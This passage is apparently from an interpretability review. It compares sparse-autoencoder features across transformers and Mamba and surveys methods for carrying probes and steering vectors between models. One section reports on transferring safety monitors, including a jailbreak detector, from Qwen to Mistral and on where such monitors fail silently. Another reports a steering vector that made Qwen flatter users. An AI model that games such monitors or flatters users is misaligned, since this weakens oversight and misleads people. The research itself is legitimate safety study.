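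Later computation can also depend on a direction that nothing in the activations distinguishes from other directions. For example, a small MLP can approximate $x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 3. Its hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, and its output adds them with weights 1, 2 and 2.

| Input | Hidden activation | Output with weights (1, 2, 2) | Output with weights (1, −2, 2) |
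|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 1 |

With weights (1, 2, 2), the output depends only on how far the activation extends along that direction, so adding the perpendicular vector (2, −1, 0) to any hidden activation doesn't change the output. But the last column shows that a network that computes a zigzag could have the same activations, and its output would depend on the direction (1, −2, 2) instead. A researcher who knows that a linear layer comes next (level 3) knows to look for a direction, but needs the weights (level 4) to identify it.

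In this example, it is easy to see from the output weights which combination of neurons the network uses. This is harder in a large layer that computes thousands of functions with overlapping groups of neurons. Each function may need several neurons, though later layers use only one combination of them. A dictionary could then contain atoms along unused combinations, and those atoms might still look meaningful because they are active on inputs relevant to the function.

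Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the network never uses, such as the tendency of two features to occur together. An autoencoder may merge two such features even if the network treats them separately. This happened to some extent in SynthSAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, most autoencoder designs explained more of the variance, but their atoms became slightly worse at detecting individual features.

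These counterexamples prove that activations alone do not always reveal which features a network uses, but they do not show that trained networks are usually like this. A dictionary can still be informative when its level of detail differs from that of the network's computation. In the colour example, adding the strengths of the blue-square and blue-circle atoms correctly measures blue, so a monitor for blue objects would work just as well. The dictionary would be less useful for explaining how the network sorts by colour, because no single atom represents the variable the network uses.

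Weights alone are also not enough to tell what a feature means, because the same weights could separate harmless inputs in one setting and dangerous ones in another. A researcher needs to see which inputs activate the feature.

Jonas and Kording (2017) had considered similar concerns in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a chip whose layout is completely known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed its activity with methods from neuroscience. A technique that splits recorded activity into a few recurring patterns picked up the clock signal and the switching between reading and writing memory. Removing transistors one at a time revealed some that only one of the games needed. These transistors carry out general operations that the game happens to depend on, so calling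 them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. Jonas and Kording concluded that their analyses found real structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information, even though they could run the chip and alter any part of it.

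## The same methods applied to different architectures

Probes and sparse autoencoders need only activation vectors, so researchers can run them on any neural network, but the results may differ between architectures. Several groups have applied the same method to a transformer and another architecture, most often Mamba, and compared the results.

### Transformer tools on recurrent language models

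*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applies three tools developed for transformers to two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. The closest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

In one test, they checked whether linear probes can recover the right answer from a model that gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned both models on eleven yes-or-no tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They fitted the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A probe that guessed at random would score 0.5.

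| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrasting pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |

(The paper's summary gives the transformer 0.52 in the last row, but its scores for the eleven tasks average 0.71.)

Neither architecture is clearly easier to read. The probes did slightly better on Mamba on average, but results varied widely between tasks. On multiplication, logistic regression scored 0.83 on Mamba and 0.48 on the transformer, while on squaring it was no better than chance on either. A related detector, which uses the probes' outputs from all layers to recognise Bob's prompts, did slightly better on the transformer.

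The second tool, the tuned lens, learns an affine map for each layer that translates the residual stream into a form the model's output layer can turn into a next-token prediction. These predictions improved steadily with depth in both recurrent models, as they do in transformers. An older version, the logit lens, applies the output layer without a learned map. It did much worse on Mamba's early layers than on RWKV's. This difference comes from Mamba's shared embedding matrix rather than from recurrence. Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens, so its early layers decode to the current token instead of the next one.

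The third tool steers a model by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream. The vector is the average difference between activations on examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent models through their fixed-size state, which a transformer lacks. Steering through both the residual stream and the state had slightly more effect than steering through one, but less than the sum of the two separate effects.

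Every experiment except this last one applied its tools to the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV have in common with transformers. The results are therefore weak evidence about recurrent networks that lack a residual stream, such as the GRUs with onion codes. The probes' success also doesn't mean that Mamba and the transformer have the same features. Each probe was trained on labelled examples from its own model, so it could succeed even if the two models stored the information in unrelated ways.

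### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares individual features of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with those of Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. Both models have a residual stream 768 coordinates wide, use the same tokenizer, and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 atoms on the residual stream after every layer of each model.

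They could not match atoms by direction, because the two models' coordinates are unrelated. Instead, they ran both models on the same million tokens and compared when the atoms were active. If $v_i$ is the list of an atom's strengths on all those tokens, the score of Pythia's atom $i$ is its best correlation with any atom in any layer of Mamba:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big).$$

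A score of 1 means that the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion.

The average was 0.74. To separate the effect of architecture from ordinary variation, Wang and colleagues made two further comparisons within the transformer.

| What differs from the original Pythia dictionaries | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder training only | 0.81 |
| Autoencoder training and the transformer's random seed | 0.76 |
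| Autoencoder training and the whole model, now Mamba | 0.74 |

By this measure, most of the mismatch comes from training the autoencoders, since two sets trained on the same model already fall short of a perfect match by 0.19. Retraining the transformer adds another 0.05 to the shortfall, and switching to Mamba adds only 0.02 more. The last figure may be too low because each Pythia atom had 589,824 possible matches in Mamba's 24 dictionaries but only 294,912 in the other transformer's 12, and a larger pool tends to contain a closer match.

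The average difference could also be small because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each atom's score against the retrained Pythia from its score against Mamba. More than 60% of the differences were close to zero, and 90% lay between −0.22 and 0.14. The same comparison with RWKV gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

More than 30% of Pythia's atoms had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but these were usually very simple features, such as one punctuation mark or word ending. Complex features, such as return statements in code, tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two atoms can respond to the same theme with different strengths on particular examples. Atoms below 0.2 mostly had no discernible meaning. The near-perfect matches are the least informative about what the models learned, because Heap and colleagues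 also found single-token atoms in untrained transformers.

The matched atoms usually lay at similar relative depths, so an atom in layer 3 of Pythia tended to match one near layer 6 of Mamba. Wang and colleagues searched all the layers for matches, so their method did not impose this pattern. The pattern is some evidence that the two models develop features in a similar order.

### How the two models copy

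Models with similar features can still compute differently. Wang and colleagues also examined induction, a simple form of copying. If "Ada" appears again after "Ada Lovelace wrote", a language model can predict "Lovelace" by looking up what followed "Ada" the first time.

If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, a transformer typically uses two attention heads to predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". The first head copies information about "Ada" into the vector at "Lovelace". When "Ada" appears again, the second head attends to that vector and copies "Lovelace" from it.

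Mamba has no attention heads. Each of its blocks mixes a token's vector with those of the previous three tokens, an operation called a local convolution, and then uses the result to update its recurrent state. To find the information that matters for copying, Wang and colleagues ran Mamba on random sequences of the same form. They replaced one internal activation at a time with its value from a sequence containing a different second token, and measured how the correct token's score changed.

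Replacing the state of layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whether the repeated tokens were 8 or 128 positions apart. Layer 20 had the next most consistent effect, at 0.7 to 2 points. Within layer 17, the important update to the state came one token after "Lovelace", at "wrote" in the example above. Replacing the input to the state at "wrote" lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing it at "Lovelace" had almost no effect. By the time the model processes "wrote", the convolution has combined "Ada" and "Lovelace", and the state stores the pair.

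Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a task about naming the recipient of a gift. They could not explain it, because Mamba could in principle store the pair at "Lovelace". A researcher who looks for the pair in Mamba's recurrent state at the position where a transformer combines the two tokens will look one token too early.

### Unequal dictionaries

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, using Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded one middle layer of each model and noted only whether each atom was active. They then compared atoms by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both atoms are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

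Nagaraj and colleagues matched each of Mamba's 12,288 atoms to the most similar of Pythia's 32,768. All but three of the matches scored above 0.35, so they describe 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned. However, they chose this cut-off after seeing the scores, which ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. If two atoms are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on only about half of the other's active tokens, and even the highest score means 58%.

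Chance agreement also depends on how often atoms are active. Two unrelated atoms would score about 0.005 if each were active on 1% of tokens, but about 0.35 if each were active on 52%. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs, so their percentage is much weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

Nagaraj and colleagues also propose that architecture affects a model's features, based on one of the three exceptions. That exception, a Mamba atom, responded to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside a foreign phrase. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after timestamps in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to group unrelated formatting details, while attention lets Pythia keep them apart.

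The dictionary sizes alone could explain this. Mamba's dictionary had 16 atoms per dimension and Pythia's had 64, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that training blends features when a dictionary has too few atoms. The larger Pythia dictionary also gave every Mamba atom more possible matches, which could inflate the general agreement. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that the atom's mixture is too orderly to come from a shortage of atoms, but they concede that the argument is qualitative and present the grouping as a hypothesis.

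Two other details in the paper make the hypothesis less plausible. The other two exceptions each had a single clear purpose, one responding to "External links" headings and the other to separators in web addresses. The vectors also came from the residual stream, not from the recurrent state whose limited size is supposed to cause the grouping.

### When single neurons are meaningful

Wang and colleagues also tried matching neurons instead of dictionary atoms. They compared neurons in Pythia's MLPs with those in Mamba's blocks, both after the activation function, and found almost no similarity. There was some reason to expect more, because the architecture favours the neuron axes at these points.

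Suppose a layer of two ReLU neurons receives (1, −1). ReLU replaces the negative number with 0, so the layer outputs (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.414, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result even after it is reversed. In a ReLU layer, the only changes of coordinates that later weights can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number.

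A feature that lies along one neuron can have its own threshold. If a feature is spread over several neurons, the activation function cuts off each part separately, which may distort the feature. This pushes training toward aligning features with neurons, although superposition works against alignment when there are more features than neurons.

In the residual stream, by contrast, the architecture gives the axes no special meaning, as Elhage and colleagues noted. Training can still give them some meaning, because optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes.

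The state of a recurrent network is also a running vector, but its axes matter if gates act on each one separately, as in a GRU. A rotation would mix coordinates that the network keeps for different lengths of time.

Favoured axes are not enough to make neurons comparable across networks. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues in which only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in transformers with different random seeds. Two networks can use the same features but divide them among neurons differently. Still, comparing neurons with sparse autoencoder atoms doesn't isolate the benefit of the autoencoders, because the neurons came from inside the blocks, the atoms came from the residual stream, and there were many more atoms to choose from.

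### Similar arrangements of features

Matching atoms one by one doesn't compare how they are arranged. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired atoms from two models by how well their activity correlated, then compared the geometry of the two sets of directions.

SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) keeps the main dimensions of each model's set of atoms and finds the weighted sums of coordinates that correlate best across the pairs. Representational similarity analysis calculates the distances between atoms within each model and checks whether atoms that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70 and representational similarity analysis gave only 0.195. Randomly paired atoms scored 0.009 and 0.0004,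 respectively.

Stretching the coordinates could contribute to this gap, because it changes distances but preserves linear relationships. A linear map could then relate the two arrangements fairly well even though their shapes differ.

The scores cover only the 10% to 30% of feature pairs that remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most active tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features matched the same one. Some groups of related features matched especially well. The 24 pairs about emotions in two Pythia models scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

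As a control, Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-70M with a version that had random weights. Similarity was very low and only 1% of pairs passed the filters, which suggests that structure in the text alone doesn't produce the similarity between trained models. However, they had trained the autoencoders for this control on far less text than the publicly available ones. With such autoencoders, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed even between trained models, so the 1% should be compared with that range, not with 20%. When they trained two autoencoders on the same model with different seeds, the average SVCCA score for matching layers was only 0.376, so a low score can reflect the autoencoders more than the models.

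All of these models are transformers, and those in each pair use the same tokenizer. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) removed the tokenizer restriction and partly relaxed the architectural one. They trained one dictionary on four transformers from different families, each with about a billion parameters, by lining up stretches of text that all four tokenizers can represent. An atom in this dictionary has a separate direction in each model, but training encourages it to be active on the same text in all of them.

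They then froze the list of atoms and fitted a new encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-2B. Three of every four blocks in that model use linear attention, which can run as a recurrence. The shared dictionary explained 97% as much of the variance as one trained for that model alone. The strengths of its atoms had a median correlation of 0.78 with those in the original models. Because the method trains for agreement, such correlations are weaker evidence than those between separately trained dictionaries.

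Ognev and colleagues did not train the atoms to have the same effects, so their tests of whether the effects match are more informative. Among the four original transformers, scores for how clearly a description fits an atom correlated at over 0.9 between models. Scores for how faithfully the description captures the atom's effect on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. The models have similar decodable features but do not necessarily use them in the same way.

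### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces its MLPs with sets of smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained one such model and one ordinary (dense) transformer on the same billion tokens. Both had five layers and the same number of parameters active per token.

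They compared the third layers of the dense model and the mixture of experts with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of feature strengths to rebuild the activations of both models. Each feature has a decoder vector for each model, and it counts as specific to one model if that model's vector is much longer than the other. They found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

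These counts depend heavily on the method. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that a standard crosscoder almost never learns features strictly exclusive to one model, because its training objective involves both. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off for counting a feature as exclusive, and the features that Chaudhari and colleagues found did not fall into three clear groups.

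At first, many features that counted as shared had nearly perpendicular decoder vectors in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the standard method overstates sharing. But separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so even a truly shared feature would normally point in unrelated directions. To correct the supposed overstatement, they forced some of the shared features to have the same decoder vector in both models, a constraint that suits a model and its fine-tuned copy better than two models trained from scratch. They also didn't compare two dense models with different seeds, so the difference between 3,226 and 910 may have little to do with experts.

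### The choice of recording site

The encoders and probes in these studies take only vectors as input, but the researchers used their knowledge of the layout to decide which vectors to collect. They knew that both networks had a residual stream and where each layer ended, so fitting and matching the dictionaries required level 2 knowledge. Recognising that the residual stream was comparable across the two designs also required some knowledge of the components around it. The steering and copying experiments required level 4 knowledge.

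The results can depend on which layer the activations come from. Lan and colleagues found the strongest similarity between middle layers and no significant similarity involving the first layer. Ognev and colleagues recorded activations at about 85% of each model's depth and report that the same procedure gives different results at half depth.

Searching every layer, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids having to guess which depths correspond, but researchers must still choose which kind of vector to analyze. Analyzing Mamba's recurrent state might give different results from analyzing its residual stream. In some recurrent models the state is a matrix, which an ordinary dictionary can handle only as one long list of numbers.

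### Similar data as an explanation

Features shared across architectures could reflect the training text more than any general tendency of neural networks. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, as was the retrained Pythia that Wang and colleagues used as a reference. Subtracting the reference model's scores removes the advantage of simple features, but not the influence of the shared text. A fuller experiment would train each architecture on two different text datasets and test whether changing the text alters the features more than changing the architecture does.

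Similar features have also been reported in vision systems that have much less in common. Lan and colleagues cite studies that found detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse detail in both artificial vision networks and the visual cortex of mice. A mouse's brain has a different layout from those networks and didn't learn from their training images, but it processes scenes with similar visual statistics, so the shared detectors may still come from the data.

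The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a broader proposal that models trained on similar data may learn related geometries. According to Lan and colleagues, its proponents found that vision and language models become more alike as the models grow and training methods improve. Ognev and colleagues note that the extent of this convergence is disputed.

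## Readouts carried from one network to another

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba by using a separate dictionary for each model and matching the atoms afterwards. A stricter test is to fit a readout on one network and use it on another. A probe's weights don't work directly on another network, because the two networks have unrelated coordinates and often a different number of them, so the researcher first learns a map between the two activation spaces. If a simple map is enough, a researcher with a probe for one network can monitor a second without labelling examples for it.

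### Moving a probe step by step

Suppose network A has a linear probe for toxic text, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, and network B has none.

1. The researcher runs the same unlabelled texts through both networks and records one vector per text from each, at matching positions such as the last token.
2. A regression finds the affine function that best predicts A's vectors from B's, $h_A \approx M h_B + c$. (Here $M$ need not be invertible, since the networks may have different widths.)
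3. A's probe reads the predicted vectors.
4. The researcher measures its accuracy on labelled texts that played no part in the first two steps.

The third step amounts to

$$w \cdot (M h_B + c) + b = (M^{\top} w) \cdot h_B + (w \cdot c + b),$$

which is an ordinary linear probe on B with weights $M^{\top} w$, fitted without any labelled activations from B.

The method needs paired inputs and matched positions, but labels for only one network. Tokenizers split the same text in different places, so the last token is a convenient position to match. The researcher must also choose a layer in each network, so the method requires level 2 knowledge of both.

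Transferring a steering vector from network A to network B requires a map from A's activations to B's, whereas transferring a probe requires a map from B's activations to A's. Suppose B's activations equal A's except that the second coordinate is ten times as large. A's probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 0.1)$ on B, and A's steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 10)$.

Model stitching is a related test that requires running the second network (level 4). An activation from the middle of one network passes through a learned map into the later layers of another, which then predict the next token. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched smaller models to larger ones from the same family, using affine maps fitted only to match activations. Prediction loss was higher than the larger model's own by 11% for GPT-2, 27% for Pythia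 and 39% for Gemma-2. The stitched Pythia and Gemma-2 models predicted worse than even the smaller models alone. Yet mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised its loss by less than 1%. The mapping had therefore preserved the information, but the larger model's later layers could not fully use it.

On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to activations mapped from Pythia-160M into the smaller model's space was on average about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Chen and colleagues also transferred whole sparse autoencoders by multiplying their encoders and atoms by the maps. These were clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the larger model, partly because their atoms can span only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. On Pythia, starting training from a transferred autoencoder reduced the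 computation needed for a good reconstruction by 30% to 50%. Transferred steering vectors for the language of a response worked well for some languages and poorly for others. The models in each pair share a basic design and training data, which makes transfer between them easier.

### Safety monitors from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor tried a harder case, two models from different developers. They argue that a set of probes can be carried from one model to the other even if the two activation spaces do not fully correspond. For example, if the probes have weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$, neither depends on the third coordinate, so we can discard it. Removing every direction that affects none of the probes leaves a space called the quotient, which has at most as many dimensions as there are probes.

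They prove that if the probes on two networks compute the same set of functions of the input, a single invertible linear map relates the two quotients, even if the discarded directions have nothing in common. Unlike their equivalence theorem for final layers, this result applies at any depth. However, it assumes that the two sets of probes agree, which experiments must test.

The experiment used eleven probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and aligned that model's quotient with Mistral-7B-Instruct using about 21,000 distinct unlabelled texts. The vectors came from the last token at 75% of each model's depth. Each score below is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Jailbreaking means trying to use prompts to get a model to break its safety rules.

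| Monitor | On Qwen-7B | Carried to Mistral-7B | Carried to a network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Four of the five monitors scored at most 0.07 lower on Mistral than on Qwen, but the jailbreaking monitor scored 0.305 lower. For toxicity and sentiment, the probes carried over from Qwen did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples from Mistral. A drop from Qwen's score could be due to a poor map between the models or to Mistral storing the feature in a less accessible form, and the drop alone is not enough to tell which.

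The carried monitors also worked on text that the target models generated. Lee and Kondor had Mistral write eight replies to each prompt and used the monitors to choose one. The share of harmful requests that Mistral substantively answered fell from 73.8% to 58.4%, while it refused 5% of harmless requests.

Both models are transformers, with widths of 3,584 and 4,096, so the result is weak evidence about other architectures. It also depends on which texts are used for alignment. When these were all movie reviews, the sentiment probe transferred but the safety probes did not, because movie reviews seldom vary along the directions that matter for safety. The texts need no labels, but the researcher must know roughly which topics they should cover.

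### Features outside the quotient

The quotient discards anything that the original probes do not cover, and Lee and Kondor use this as a warning sign. They measure coverage by the in-span fraction. If $u_{\parallel}$ is the part of a new probe's direction $u$ that the existing probes span, this fraction is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert u_{\parallel} \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

For the two example probes, a new direction $(0.1,\ 0,\ 0.995)$ has an in-span fraction of 0.01. Computing this fraction requires only the source model, so it can be done before anyone has labels for the target.

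They tested this by leaving three properties out of a set of eight probes, then carrying probes for those properties to Mistral both through the quotient and through a map between the full activation spaces.

| Property left out | In-span fraction | Through the quotient | Through the full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
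| Overall harmfulness | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

The full map transferred the first two well. Lee and Kondor still count such cases as silent failures when they occur on every target model, because nothing in the alignment indicated that the monitor would work. This happened for 5 of 21 properties with the eleven-probe set and for 8 with a five-probe set.

A monitor that scores 0.929 is hardly a failure, but someone with no labels for the target cannot see that score and needs another reason to trust the monitor. The in-span fraction provides only a rough one. Explicit content was almost entirely outside the quotient, yet a monitor for it still scored 0.777 through the quotient, probably because explicit content correlates with properties inside the quotient. Abstaining whenever the fraction is low would therefore reject many monitors that work.

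### Steering vectors lose more than probes

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probing and steering vectors between the same models, so the losses from transfer can be compared. They tested truthfulness and sentiment vectors on every ordered pair of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 Wikipedia passages unrelated to either concept.

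In all 12 cases, the carried probe kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's margin above chance. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.97, a carried probe that keeps 85% of the margin scores 0.90. The carried steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors. In 11 of the 12 cases, this percentage was lower than the corresponding probe's.

Part of this gap arises because the original probes scored close to the maximum, where even a sizeable loss of separation between the classes changes the score little. On a scale with no maximum, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their original score, and the steering vectors kept less than the probes in nine cases. The maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on texts about the two concepts, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text, so they may account for some of the steering loss. Nine cases were inconclusive by thresholds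 that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, and they describe their result as a tendency. Ognev and colleagues found a similar pattern for atoms, whose descriptions matched between models much better than their effects did.

Most blocks in the Qwen3.5-2B model that Ognev and colleagues studied use linear attention. If the 9B version has the same design, some of these transfers were between different architectures. The sentiment vectors carried from Llama and Gemma into Qwen kept at least 80% on both measures.

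Researchers who have the weights of two models can fit a map between them without running either one on text. The Emb2Emb method pairs the rows of the models' output matrices that stand for the same token. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes fitting the map by least squares on 100,000 tokens. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), steering vectors transferred this way within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families usually had effects similar to those of the original vectors, even between models of different widths.

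*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) transfers vectors between language models from different families, across 56 ordered pairs. Each vector makes a model more likely to produce a particular word. The paper describes activations by how changes to them affect the output, which also requires level 4 knowledge. At 87% of the models' depth, a rotation was enough to transfer the vectors. The intended word ranked first among 2,500 candidates 97% to 99.5% of the time, and its log-probability rose by 17.6, compared with 17.3 for the target model's own vectors. The transferred vectors worked better than Sadeghi and Becker's, but promoting a word late in the network is a simpler task than making a model more truthful.

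### From transformers to Mamba

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested linear maps between Mamba-1.4B and four transformers, which have a clearly different architecture. The transformers were of similar size to Mamba and came from different developers. The researchers used 160 short English texts and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each text. They fitted each map on 128 texts, then checked whether the mapped vector for each of the other 32 was closest to the target model's vector for the same text. Random guessing would pick the right text with probability 0.03.

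At the final layer, accuracy averaged 0.82, and 0.85 on a second set of texts. The most accurate map, at 0.97, was between Mamba and a transformer. On a cruder measure, whether the same text is most similar to a given text in both models, Mamba agreed less with the transformers (0.23) than they did with each other (0.39). Gabriel and colleagues suggest that Mamba's activations are compatible with those of the transformers but rotated or scaled differently.

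They also reduced each model's activations to 100 dimensions and then placed all five models in one shared space using only rotations. This worked better than separate maps at the final layer (0.91 and 0.93) but much worse in the middle of the networks (0.26 to 0.40, against 0.56 to 0.67 for separate maps). On commands and lists, which were not used to fit the shared space, accuracy was 0.90, where chance is 0.10. On mathematical expressions it was only 0.30.

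This small study, run on a laptop, shows that a linear map can relate Mamba to a transformer well enough for retrieval. Recognising which text a vector came from is not the same as reading a feature, because a few distinctive words could be enough to identify the text. The study does not show how much accuracy a probe would lose when carried from one network to the other.

### Dictionaries trained on several networks at once

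A joint dictionary learns the features and how they correspond across networks at the same time. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Thasarathan and colleagues, each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all the networks share one list of atom strengths. Each training step picks one network at random, encodes its activation into the list, and trains every network's decoder to rebuild that network's activation from the list. An atom therefore has to be informative about all the networks. SPARC, a later method by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, also forces the same atoms to be active in every network.

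Thasarathan and colleagues trained a shared sparse autoencoder on ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, three transformer vision models with different training. They compared its atoms with those of dictionaries trained on each model alone. The share of atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to their counterparts was 38% for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Joint training may have displaced many features specific to one model. But in work that Chanin cites, two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same language model shared only about 30% of their atoms, so the low overlap could also be the usual variation between runs.

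*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes these methods for aligning features only by index. Each network keeps its own version of every atom, and a new network needs a new encoder and decoder.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a modified crosscoder on language models. It reserves some atoms for each model and shares the rest between them. They trained it on 100 million pairs of matched tokens from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both transformers. It explained 82% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder.

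To test the atoms that a crosscoder shared between Llama and Qwen, researchers took steering vectors for three traits of Llama's behaviour, such as sycophancy. For each vector, they found the shared atoms closest in direction and averaged the matching Qwen atoms, weighted by similarity. Adding the translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user much as Llama had. No atom had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so the crosscoder had not simply learned these vectors as atoms.

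The reserved atoms are evidence about what fails to transfer. Adding one of Qwen's atoms increased the model's agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and subtracting it reduced that agreement. Adding one of Llama's made the model assert American superiority, but subtracting it produced no interpretable change. When Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separately fitted linear map to transfer each direction to the other model, it did not produce similar behaviour there. They caution that the other model may still represent the concept without having a matching direction for it. Most reserved atoms did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the Llama atom appeared in only two of three training runs with the same settings.

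### Translation without paired texts

All the maps so far depend on knowing which vectors in one network correspond to which in the other. Jha and colleagues dropped this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), for models that turn a whole text into a single vector. Their method, vec2vec, takes a collection of vectors from each model, computed from different texts, and learns to translate between them through a shared space. Training favours translations that, as a group, resemble the target model's real vectors, and that recover the original vectors when translated back.

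When text vectors were translated from the Granite embedding model to GTE, their average cosine similarity to GTE's own vectors for the same texts was 0.87, and the correct vector was the closest candidate 95% of the time. For translation to another model, GTR, the figures were 0.80 and 99%. A standard method for matching two clouds of points reached a similarity of 0.85 for GTE but almost never found the right text, ranking it around 2,700th on average. A high average similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that individual texts are matched correctly.

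This is the closest any transfer method comes to level 1, since it needs neither common inputs nor a description of the models. However, all three models are transformers trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so their vectors are more likely to agree than the hidden states of two language models. The method also depends on the clouds of vectors having irregular shapes. If a cloud looks the same after a quarter turn, no method can use unpaired data alone to distinguish the correct translation from one that is a quarter turn off.

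### The shared-representation hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, could explain why transfer succeeds. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when their architecture, data and modality differ. On this view, images and texts are two projections of the same reality, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brain activity. The strongest evidence is the growing similarity between vision and language models, because their inputs have so little in common.

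In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that similarity scores can rise with a network's size alone. With 100 texts and 1,000 coordinates, a linear map can generally match one network's vectors to another's perfectly, even when the texts are shuffled. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues therefore compared each score with scores from shuffled data. After this correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

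Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to a maximum over layers can itself remove the overall trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that agreement between models would not establish a single reality behind their data.

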